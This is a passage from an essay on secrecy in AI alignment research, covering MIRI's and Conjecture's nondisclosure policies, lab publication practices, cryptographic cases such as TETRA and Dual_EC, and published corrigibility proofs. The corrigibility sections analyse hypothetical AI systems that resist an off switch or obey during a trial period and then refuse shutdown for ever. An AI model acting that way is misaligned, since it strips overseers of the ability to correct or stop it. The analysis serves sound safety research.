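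Soares didn't know whether the project failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He didn't discuss whether secrecy contributed. It might have, since an outside reader could have found a flaw in the theory sooner. But plenty of ambitious open research fails too, and nobody ran an open version of this project for comparison.

Many at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it, which would have been a reason to keep withholding it in 2020. MIRI doesn't seem to have published the technical details since, even though a record of what failed could keep other groups from repeating it. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, whether it worked or why.

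MIRI's other research was also mostly secret. It published some theory in 2020, including Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, but warned readers that its public work was not representative of all its research.

MIRI repeated its verdict on the project in a 2024 strategy update, and that year it also closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of agents. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave a personal view of its record. Sabien considered the Agent Foundations team a clear success because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency, and also counted a recent book for the general public as a clear success. A large, speculative "research push of 2020/2021" had produced essentially nothing, but Sabien still considered it the right bet. This may be the project that began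 in 2017, although the dates don't quite match.

Outsiders could read both of Sabien's successes, but that doesn't show that openness made the difference, since MIRI knew from the start that the research push was a long shot. The comparison is also unfair to secret work, because an idea can't become foundational to a field that has never seen it.

### How secrecy affected researchers

Other people besides Soares found secrecy helpful. A reader who worked on preventing biological threats recognised the strain of separating what one thinks about from what one may discuss. Someone who knew MIRI's researchers had the impression that many of them preferred to say nothing about their work because that was simpler than deciding in every conversation what they could safely mention. Another defender said the policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide too early, and that MIRI could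 release a project without much bureaucracy if everyone on it thought it should obviously be public.

Abram Demski worked on agent foundations at MIRI until the team closed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI assumed that something would happen if they found something good enough, but he never understood what. He also thought secret research is significantly slower because it gets less feedback, though he noted that some colleagues disagreed. He planned to do more of his own work in the open, but still believed that some research should be secret, mainly dangerous work on making AI more capable.

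Soares and Demski may both be right, because they were describing different stages of research. People may come up with more ideas in private, where nobody has to worry about how an idea will look or where it might lead. But mistakes are harder to find there, since everyone has heard the same arguments. A group could hold closed retreats for the early stage and still publish the ideas that hold up.

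*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a later project. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team that took advice from Soares. The team worried that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI as well as for aligning it. They feared that if they talked to other alignment researchers, it might spread to OpenAI and speed up its progress. Kwa later decided that the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

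When a reader called the worry extraordinary, Kwa replied with some very rough numbers. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. The chance of harm is the product of the two:

careful: 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

talking freely: 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%

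On Kwa's figures, talking freely would have added about 5 percentage points to the risk. When he was still confident in the team's methods, he would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, which would have made the increase about 16 points. His estimate of the danger fell by two-thirds because he came to think less of the ideas. Researchers are often most hopeful at the start of a project, so that may also be when they are most inclined to overrate the danger of sharing it.

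The team was also more secretive than its agreement required. Soares explained that members owed confidentiality not to him but to their team leader, Vivek Hebbar, who could use his own judgement. Soares had tried to tell the whole team this, but perhaps they hadn't understood. Kwa said that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, but the team usually preferred to ask him. A participant in the same discussion had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, although nobody had to work under them. Such misunderstandings are hard to correct because people who are unsure what they may discuss also tend to avoid discussing the rules.

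MIRI's secrecy also applied between colleagues. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left before the 2018 announcement, recalled that MIRI had told staff not to ask one another what they were working on, in case somebody had to reveal having a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor objected that this concealed only who had a secret project, from which a rival would learn almost nothing about AI. Letting people say "I'm working on something secret" would have protected the content just as well.

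Soares thought Taylor was truthfully reporting events as Taylor remembered them. He felt misunderstood on some points, but his example was about MIRI's plans, not this rule. Other readers pointed out that armies and intelligence agencies restrict information in the same way, because even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. Someone who had done classified work for an American company agreed that such rules were normal, but said they also discouraged employees from admitting to financial or mental health problems, because they might lose their security clearance. Taylor wrote about severe mental health problems in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. Commenters disputed what had caused them, so the case is poor evidence about how secrecy affects health.

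Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, avoided most of these difficulties by publishing the vast majority of her work. She didn't pursue research that she thought would increase the risk from AI, so she considered the danger when choosing a subject, before she had a result to hide. She kept some work to herself, mostly early ideas that she never developed. Her approach wouldn't have satisfied Soares, who wanted researchers to be free to explore ideas that were only probably safe. Whether it is better depends on how many of the important ideas are of that kind, and Soares suspected that most of them might be.

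### Conjecture's procedure

MIRI's announcement gave reasons for secrecy but few instructions. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out much more detailed rules. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier found dangerous information difficult to manage at EleutherAI, an open community of AI researchers. He said the policy was meant to ensure that information spread only deliberately, since nobody can undo its spread.

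The policy gives every project one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | It becomes private if every member of the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and one other organisation | It becomes public if every member agrees and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
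| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumes it will stay so |

Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", who knew about every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Before telling anyone else about a secret project, a member had to consult the project leader and give the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous decision. Each project had a document listing who knew about it and which details they could discuss more widely. Staff were to share everything else by word of mouth where possible.

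Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders, but promised to treat accidental leaks differently. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or his deputy would if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture hoped to consult well-known alignment researchers, such as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, when deciding whether to publish, though it hadn't yet confirmed who would take part.

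The policy justifies its short lists with some arithmetic. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

The same mathematics applies to the rule for releasing a secret. One reader partly noticed this, objecting that a secret becomes harder to make private as more people know it, because all of them must agree. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of 5 will agree 59% of the time, but a team of 20 only 12%. So a large team is both more likely to leak its work and less likely to release it properly.

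Another reader on the forum where Conjecture posted the policy worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, because only he knew all the secrets. The reader also expected the coordinator to become a bottleneck and proposed deadlines, such as a same-day answer to anyone who wanted to tell a particular person about a private project. Conjecture's rules were looser in one respect than those Taylor described at MIRI, because staff could generally tell others that they had a secret project, as long as they said nothing more about it.

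Conjecture also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues, largely by talking about work. In its policy, Conjecture suggested that nobody should have only secret projects, and that a team might tell a trusted friend the outline of its work. This was partly for security, because Conjecture thought people who felt isolated were more likely to leak. It also planned to generally avoid hiring people who find secrets difficult.

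Conjecture's policy applies only to information that could speed up progress towards AGI. This includes code or theories that help train networks faster, and even Conjecture's interest in a published training technique, since revealing it might draw attention to the technique. The policy explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation. It wouldn't cover an employee's discovery of a powerful way to manipulate people, unless the discovery also made AI more capable. Conjecture allowed for extending the policy to other hazards, and its labels and lists would work just as well for a response model.

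Conjecture planned to review the policy every three months. One reader asked for a public report after six months, but noted that the report itself might leak information. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published one, so outsiders know how the policy was supposed to work but not how many projects it covered or whether anyone broke it.

### Judging work that outsiders can't see

Soares had predicted that donors would find MIRI harder to assess. A reviewer who advised donors on alignment organisations objected that MIRI might be silent because it had important secrets, because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its researchers enjoyed believing that their work was too exciting to share. The reviewer added that clever people working in isolation have often spent years on pointless work, and feared that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers.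 Someone who can't see MIRI's work has reason to worry both that none of it is good and that the best of it is hidden, although one reader found it funny that the reviewer suspected both.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a secretive group has made a major discovery. If the group would publish nothing either way, its silence gives the donor no information, and the estimate should stay at 30% even after five years. A long gap in publications from a group that normally publishes, however, suggests that its work is going badly.

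Kosoy replied that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone. On this view, secret research is a little like a charity's overheads, and the organisation is still worth funding if its public work is good enough to justify the whole budget. This argument works less well for MIRI in 2020, because the project that mattered most to its leaders was secret.

MIRI kept raising money despite its secrecy, at least at first. In 2020 it received about $4.4 million from Open Philanthropy and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had earlier asked outside experts to review MIRI's published papers, but small donors have fewer ways to check the institute's work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of the institute's projects and what each had cost. For projects too dangerous to describe,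 the reader suggested giving the hours of work, the general type and whether the project was still going.

Sabien confirmed that MIRI had made its research closed by default for fear of speeding up AI, but said that this wasn't why it published no complete list of projects and costs. MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, and accepted that some donors would go elsewhere. So even people who followed MIRI closely had wrongly blamed gaps in its reporting on its caution about dangerous information. The reader's request shows that a group can account for secret work in some detail without revealing it. Donors couldn't judge the quality of the research from hours and costs, but they could see how much of the budget they had to take on trust.

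The data that Clark had hoped for is therefore one-sided. Quite a few people have written about the drawbacks of secrecy, though those who chose to write may not be typical, while the benefits would be harms that never happened. AI has advanced enormously since 2018, mostly through the deep learning that MIRI wanted to replace, and as far as outsiders know it didn't need MIRI's secret ideas. This suggests that withholding them didn't slow the field much, but it doesn't show what someone would have done with them if they had been published.

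Secrecy may also affect researchers who have no secrets. In early 2023 one forum contributor asked whether independent safety researchers were becoming ineffective, because MIRI had stopped publishing by default and OpenAI no longer released details of its models. An outsider might spend a year on a problem that a private team had already solved, or study a weakness that the newest systems no longer had. The contributor proposed that laboratories let outsiders who signed confidentiality agreements read their private research. Someone with a similar plan had already asked researchers about it and found that it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Publishing research doesn't always prevent duplicated work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks,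 keep rediscovering published methods because they don't engage with the established conferences.

### Publication at the large laboratories

The large AI companies publish a lot of safety research, including some that a cautious reader might have expected them to withhold. Google DeepMind published its experiments on harmful manipulation, and OpenAI described a bug that reversed its model's goal. But they have become more selective. OpenAI said in its charter, as Axios reported in 2018, that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future."

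Transformer reports that the real restrictions began around 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind were turning their research into products, and that they had more to do with business. Communications staff could stop a paper because it might alarm the public or help a competitor. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The former employee said this also affected which projects people began, since few want to spend months on work they may never be allowed to publish.

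Soares had hoped that secrecy would free researchers from thinking about their audience. Company review had the opposite effect here, because the researchers wanted to publish and had to guess what the reviewers would accept. The effect of secrecy seems to depend largely on whether researchers choose it for themselves.

A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. If so, the published record is misleading even when every paper in it is correct. Suppose a company finishes ten studies with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, then publishes nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones. About 64% of its published studies will be reassuring, compared with half of all the studies it finished. A policy meant to prevent misuse would bias the record differently, by holding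 back the methods that worked best.

These accounts come from a few people, mostly about one company, and practice may have changed since they left. The companies also give reasons closer to MIRI's. When the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version, saying it could help other developers move faster. Withholding evidence for that reason serves a company's commercial interest as well as public safety.

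### Sequent and the return to open theory

Sequent, a nonprofit founded in 2026, has ambitions close to MIRI's, but unlike MIRI, its default is to publish openly and quickly, "subject to dual-use review". Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want theoretical reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it, and they hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first.

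Like MIRI in 2018, Sequent's founders think there is very little time. MIRI concluded that it should stop explaining itself and get on with the research. Sequent draws the opposite conclusion, because it expects progress to come from combining partial results from different fields. Its founders point out that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have very few chances to learn from each other.

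MIRI was looking for a new way to build AI, which might have helped anyone trying to build it, whereas Sequent mostly wants to understand and direct the training methods that companies already use. A competitor would therefore have less to gain from a proof that one of those methods is safe under certain assumptions. The manipulation argument could still apply to some of Sequent's work, such as research on how training shapes a model's behaviour. Sequent's founding post doesn't explain who will carry out the dual-use review or what would make a paper fail it.

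Sequent may also have to protect other organisations' secrets. It plans to automate much of its research with the most advanced AI models, and it expects that their developers may refuse to share them with groups that lack good security. It would like to give smaller organisations the software it builds to automate research, but doesn't yet know how much the security requirements will allow it to share.

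## What errors does open scrutiny find?

Some of MIRI's researchers thought secrecy deprived them of useful feedback, but nobody can count the mistakes outsiders would have found in work they never saw. There is better evidence from cryptography, where outsiders eventually obtained several secret designs and could say what was wrong with them and how long the faults had been there.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

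In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design. In modern terms, it should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short secret value that its users choose.

The reason is that users can replace a stolen key the same day, but if they relied on a secret design and a spy steals it, they need new machines. The principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish, and governments keep secret some ciphers that they believe would stay secure if published.

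Cryptographers also have a reason to prefer published designs. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable, so the main evidence for them is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed. Suppose a new design has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each team that studies it independently would have a 20% chance of finding that flaw. If n teams look and find nothing, the chance that the design is flawed is

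0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1)

The chance that a cipher has an undiscovered flaw is still 39% after two teams have examined it and found nothing, but about 10% after ten have. A secret cipher that only two teams have examined may be as secure as a public one, but its users have less reason to believe that it is.

An alignment method has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. In the loan system, the borrower's values resemble a key in being short and different for each person, but she can't change them if someone steals the file that records them. The response model is large, and a stolen copy would keep working because people would still react in the same ways. The closest match is a password that controls who may change the system's goal. It is small and easy to replace, but it protects only the owner's copy. A manipulator who has read the method can build another copy and choose its goal.

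Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument against building a system that serves people only as long as nobody understands it, but it doesn't show that publishing the method is harmless. A good cipher still protects its users from someone who has read the design, whereas a response model can be used against people who never used the original system.

### A radio cipher with a shortened key

TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, emergency services, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995 and published most of it, but let manufacturers see the encryption algorithms only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2021 three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue set out to extract the algorithms from a radio, and in July 2023 they announced five vulnerabilities, two of them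 critical.

One critical flaw was in TEA1, a cipher for commercial users that some police forces outside Europe also relied on. ETSI described its key as 80 bits long, but a step inside the cipher cut this to 32 bits. That reduces the number of keys an attacker has to try by a factor of

2⁸⁰ / 2³² = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion

Consumer hardware can try all the remaining keys in minutes. When people suggested that 32 bits might have been enough in the 1990s, the researchers ran the attack on a laptop from 1998.

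ETSI knew about the weakness, and for 28 years secrecy hid it mainly from the people who relied on the cipher. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the committee responsible for TETRA, why the cipher was so weak. He said that export controls had required it, and that users weren't told because the algorithms were private. According to Crypto Museum, the confidential specification clearly showed the reduction, and an ETSI spokeswoman said the manufacturers knew. Some governments may have known too. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, which described the encryption in TETRA equipment bound for Iran as weaker than 40 bits.

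The other critical flaw looks like an honest mistake. TETRA radios encrypt messages using the network's time, which the network broadcasts without proving that the broadcast is genuine. An attacker who imitates a base station can use this to decrypt messages, whichever cipher the radio uses. Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI hadn't really been aware of three of the vulnerabilities, and that all except the one in TEA1 were in the public part of the standard. In fact, another was in the authentication algorithm, which was also secret. But Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, agree that outsiders could have found one of the most severe flaws without seeing any secret cipher. They speculate that the secrecy discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. If so, owners who publish a method's goal but withhold its response model may find that few people check the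 goal.

ETSI had meanwhile designed replacement ciphers and, on the advice of governments, kept those secret too. In October 2023, its members agreed to publish every algorithm. In its announcement, ETSI (2023) accepted that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a design is widely used.

Scrutiny can also clear a design of suspicion. One cryptographer told Zetter that an odd component in another cipher, TEA3, "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, and his team examined the component. They found it badly made but saw no way to exploit it.

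Midnight Blue had advised TEA1's users to add a second layer of encryption. In 2025 its researchers extracted one such encryption product from a radio and found that it shortened its key from 128 bits to 56 (Schneier, 2025, *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*).

Nobody has shown that criminals or spies used any of these flaws, although an attack on TEA1 would leave no trace. To avoid helping attackers, the researchers gave governments and manufacturers more than 18 months' notice and never released their attack code. Open scrutiny of a design is compatible with delaying disclosure and withholding the most dangerous details.

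### A random number generator with a hidden key

Dual_EC is a different case because its designers published the algorithm and kept only one fact secret. The algorithm generates the random numbers that computers use to make keys. It holds a secret number s and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, here called A and B. At each step it outputs a number taken from the point sB and takes its next secret number from the point sA. Recovering s from sB is infeasible, so someone who sees the output should learn nothing about what comes next.

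But suppose the designer chose the points so that A = dB and kept d. Anyone who knows d can take one output and calculate

d × (sB) = s × (dB) = sA

which gives the generator's next secret number and so all its later output. (The generator trims each output slightly, but an attacker can try every possible value of the missing part.)

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how this generator became a standard. The generator appeared in a public draft in June 2004. That October John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked a colleague where the second point came from. The colleague replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected a safer way to generate it and had forbidden him to discuss that option publicly. Two Certicom employees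 had worked out the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told an American standards committee about it that year. NIST still adopted the generator in June 2006, though academics had also shown that its output was biased.

The public learned of the possible back door in August 2007, when Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. NIST declined to withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. Outsiders couldn't supply that evidence, since only the NSA knew how it had chosen the points. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos that appeared to confirm the back door. By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual_EC. RSA Security had made it the default in one of its libraries, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA denied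 having agreed to use a generator that it knew was flawed. NIST dropped Dual_EC from its draft guidance in 2014 and made the removal final in 2015.

Outsiders took about three years to warn the public about Dual_EC, compared with 28 for TEA1, so publication seems to have helped a great deal. Removing the generator took nearly seven more years, largely because the one remaining secret made the accusation impossible to prove. Critics of a partly published alignment method could face the same problem. If the owners released their equations but not the origin of the numbers in them, a critic might show that the numbers could favour the lender, but not that anyone had chosen them for that purpose.

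### Where proved systems fail

The shortened key in TEA1 was deliberate, and the back door in Dual_EC almost certainly was too. An honest alignment group has more reason to worry about ordinary mistakes. Formal proofs can't rule out all of these, because a computer-checked proof covers only what is in the specification, and it holds only if the checking software works and the assumptions about everything around the program are true.

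Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well those conditions hold in practice. They examined three research systems with computer-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. They read the code, tested it under network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

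| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | The server erased its old backup before the new one was safe |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that had just been tested, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program at all |
| The proved protocol itself | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

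The connecting code failed because the proofs made false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but messages between its servers could arrive twice or not at all. Nine of these 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

The researchers expected IronFleet's specification to require the server to ignore duplicate requests, but they found that it didn't. When they changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicates, the program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to specify this behaviour, so they didn't consider the omission a bug.

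The worst tool bug was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its report. The program stopped reading after the first message, so it missed a second message about the prover crashing. It then reported success, even for code that asserted something false.

Verification was still worth the effort. Four unverified systems in real use had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, although Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly. A proved component can fail only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another that hides it. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing software, also credits formal specifications with preventing a great many bugs. It adds that they are rarely complete and that working code depends on its programmers' assumptions.

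An alignment method's specification includes the value function, and its assumptions include the response model. An outsider could have seen from the pill system's specification alone that the system counted only pills taken, not whether they made the patient ill. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the parts containing the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, so checking them takes far less reading than checking a whole proof, but outsiders can do this only if the owners publish those lines.

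### Gaps in published alignment proposals

An off switch is useful only if an AI system lets people press it. A system that maximises expected value may resist, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the system uncertain about what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such a system treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

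Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to someone, and only that person knows which. If the system goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0. If it waits, and the person switches it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The system therefore prefers to leave the switch in the person's hands, although nobody programmed it to obey.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when one premise of the CIRL theorems fails. The theorems guarantee that people lose nothing on average when the system overrides them, but only if its beliefs about what they want are correct once it has taken their instructions into account. That requires its programmers to have given it the right starting probabilities and the right description of the goals people might have.

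In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the system considers them equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

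The system is faulty and θ is 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, and each of those costs 50. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result can't be better than

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system's expected gain is higher if it carries on than if it stops. OpenAI made this kind of sign error in practice two years later, while training GPT-2.

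Carey then gave the system a switch that it was programmed to obey. The person could ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system disobeyed, and the average result was 0.9. This worked only while the system couldn't avoid the switch.

Carey found gaps in two other published proposals. One was Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", which gives a system as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. Carey showed that under a simple version of this proposal, the system would still avoid the shutdown switch if it gained even slightly by doing so, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else. Carey admitted that this version was naive but couldn't find a satisfactory one in the same setting.

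The other proposal, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, was meant to detect errors in the system's model of people. The system obeys during a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if it could predict its instructions accurately. Carey imagined a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one because its model treats them as identical. The person repeatedly chooses the good action, the system predicts this perfectly, and once the trial ends it performs the bad one for ever. If the good action was to shut down, the system passes the test and then never shuts down. Carey's reply came out about four months after the proposal.

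Carey agreed that the original theorems hold for a system with no errors in its model, but argued that people need an off switch precisely when something has gone wrong. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly misprogrammed.

Later work built on the criticism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites both Carey's result and the opposite problem, that too much uncertainty makes a system perform badly. It suggests testing other mechanisms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of situations, no system that maximises a single reward can meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction. It proposes several separate rewards, ranked so that safety comes before the task.

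Carey needed the exact statement of each theorem to find these gaps, but no code or data about people. If the original researchers had announced only that they could prove their system would accept being switched off, no outsider could have seen the condition that failed. MIRI, which closed most of its own research the following year, supported Carey's work.

### How many people read alignment papers?

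Publishing a paper exposes its errors only if somebody reads it carefully. Hundreds of cryptographers attend the conference where Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk, and a cryptographer can build a career on breaking a well-known cipher. Alignment theory has far fewer specialists. If nobody studies a paper, publishing it does not improve security and might still help a manipulator.

Even in cryptography, published work can have too few readers. Much of TETRA was public for more than two decades before anyone published a thorough analysis, and Midnight Blue needed a grant from a Dutch foundation to do it. Kelsey, one of the two people credited with writing NIST's standard, wrote in a draft that he had reached the limit of his competence on Dual_EC and asked for help from others, including the NSA. Another American standards body also published Dual_EC, but charged enough for its standard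 to discourage independent readers.

This objection lowers the value of openness, but Carey's paper suggests that a theoretical proposal may need only a few good readers. In the earlier calculation, two teams, each with a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, reduced its probability from 50% to 39% by finding none. One reader with a 50% chance of spotting it would reduce that probability to 33%. Finding the weakness in a theorem's assumptions takes time and the right background, but it doesn't require taking hardware apart.

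Researchers announced a new journal in 2026 to get alignment papers more of this attention. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. The reviewers of each accepted paper will write an accompanying guide to its main contribution, intended readers and weaknesses. Language models will flag checkable errors and compare the reviewers' comments with the paper. The journal will begin with foundational work, including formal safety proofs, which machine learning conferences often neglect. Its founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

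They acknowledge that the journal could fail. It also can't do much about work that nobody submits, and two or three paid reviewers can't replace years of attempts to break a design. But if alignment papers have too few readers, paying people to read them addresses the problem more directly than withholding the papers. The journal's ethics review will look for immediate, demonstrable harms, so it probably wouldn't reject a method just because someone might later reverse it.

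### The cost of believing a flawed method

In much of mathematics, a false theorem misleads other mathematicians until someone corrects it. People want a proof about an AI system so that they can rely on the system, so a mistake in the proof can do the most damage after they have accepted it.

Suppose the loan system has a 20% chance of a fault that steers borrowers to the worse loan, and staff who read its messages would catch the fault 90% of the time. The chance that borrowers are harmed is 0.20 × 0.1 = 2%. If a proof then reduces the chance of a fault to 5%, but the lender trusts the proof enough to stop checking messages, the chance of harm rises to 5%. Carey's argument implies a similar danger. Engineers who believed that uncertainty alone would make an AI accept being switched off might see no need for a separate shutdown module.

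TETRA's users had to make decisions of this kind. Murgatroyd said British users added a second layer of encryption to a cipher stronger than TEA1. A pipeline operator who thought TEA1 had an 80-bit key had less reason to pay for a second layer.

A fault in a system that influences people may also produce no complaints, so a faulty value function can run for years without obvious problems. People may not notice anything odd, as in Li and Yin's experiments, and a borrower who takes the worse loan may never learn that the system should have shown her a comparison table.

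## Can a secret proof or program be checked without being shown?

Outsiders found the faults in TETRA and in the off-switch theorems by reading the designs. Owners who won't show a method can still offer evidence that it works, and the oldest way is to use it to solve problems that someone else has chosen.

### A contest over cubic equations

In sixteenth-century Italy, a university teacher's salary and reappointment depended on public contests in which two scholars set each other problems. A new method could help a scholar win, so he had good reason to keep it secret. In about 1505 or 1515, Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, found out how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, but he never published the solution. His pupil Antonio Maria Fior boasted that he knew it. In 1535 Fior entered a contest with Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of commercial arithmetic in Venice, as MacTutor's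 *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* recounts.

Each man left thirty sealed problems with a notary and had 40 or 50 days to solve the other's. All of Fior's problems were of dal Ferro's type. One asked for a number that makes five when added to its cube (x³ + x = 5). The answer, about 1.516, is hard to find, but anyone can check it by multiplication.

Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. It tells the solver to find two numbers u and v such that

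u − v = q and u × v = (p/3)³

and then x = ∛u − ∛v. For Fior's problem, u is about 5.0074 and v about 0.0074, which gives 1.516. By his own account, Tartaglia solved all thirty problems within two hours. Fior could not solve any of Tartaglia's, which were all of different kinds.

Tartaglia's answers were strong evidence that he could solve this type of equation, because a rival had chosen the problems and nobody needed to see his rule to check the answers. Fior also had a secret method, but a judge who went by his score would have concluded that he had none.

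The contest also didn't show where the method would fail. Tartaglia later told the rule to Girolamo Cardano, a physician in Milan, who swore to keep it secret. Cardano tried the companion rule, for x³ = px + q, on the equation x³ = 9x + 10 and couldn't make it work. The rule calls for the square root of a negative number whenever (p/3)³ is larger than (q/2)². Here those values are 27 and 25, so the problem arises even though the equation has an ordinary solution, 1 + √6. This can't happen with Fior's type of equation, so more problems like his would not have exposed it.

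Tartaglia didn't know how to handle such cases either. He told Cardano that his approach was "entirely false", and wrote a note to himself about turning Cardano away from the right track, according to MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. Someone who finds a flaw in a secret method usually has to ask its owner about it, and the owner may not want to answer honestly.

Challenges can also reveal the secret. Fior's boast prompted Tartaglia to look for the rule, although a respected textbook called a general solution impossible. Tartaglia later refused to send Cardano even one solved problem, because Cardano would have understood the rule from it at once.

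An alignment group could hold a similar contest by letting outsiders describe borrowers to its loan system and see which message it shows for each one. But nobody can confirm by multiplication that a message served a borrower's interests. If the system also showed its predictions of how people would react, anyone who collected enough of them could fit a copy of the response model.

### Fixing a text before showing it

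A hash commitment lets an owner fix a text now and reveal it later. Suppose the lender promises a regulator that it won't change the system's goal. The lender runs the file containing the goal through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. If a borrower complains a year later, the lender hands over the file, and the regulator hashes it and checks that the result matches the published string.

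The string shouldn't reveal the file, but short files are easy to guess. If outsiders know the file contains only two whole numbers between −20 and 20, they can hash all 41 × 41 = 1,681 possible pairs and see which one matches the string. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

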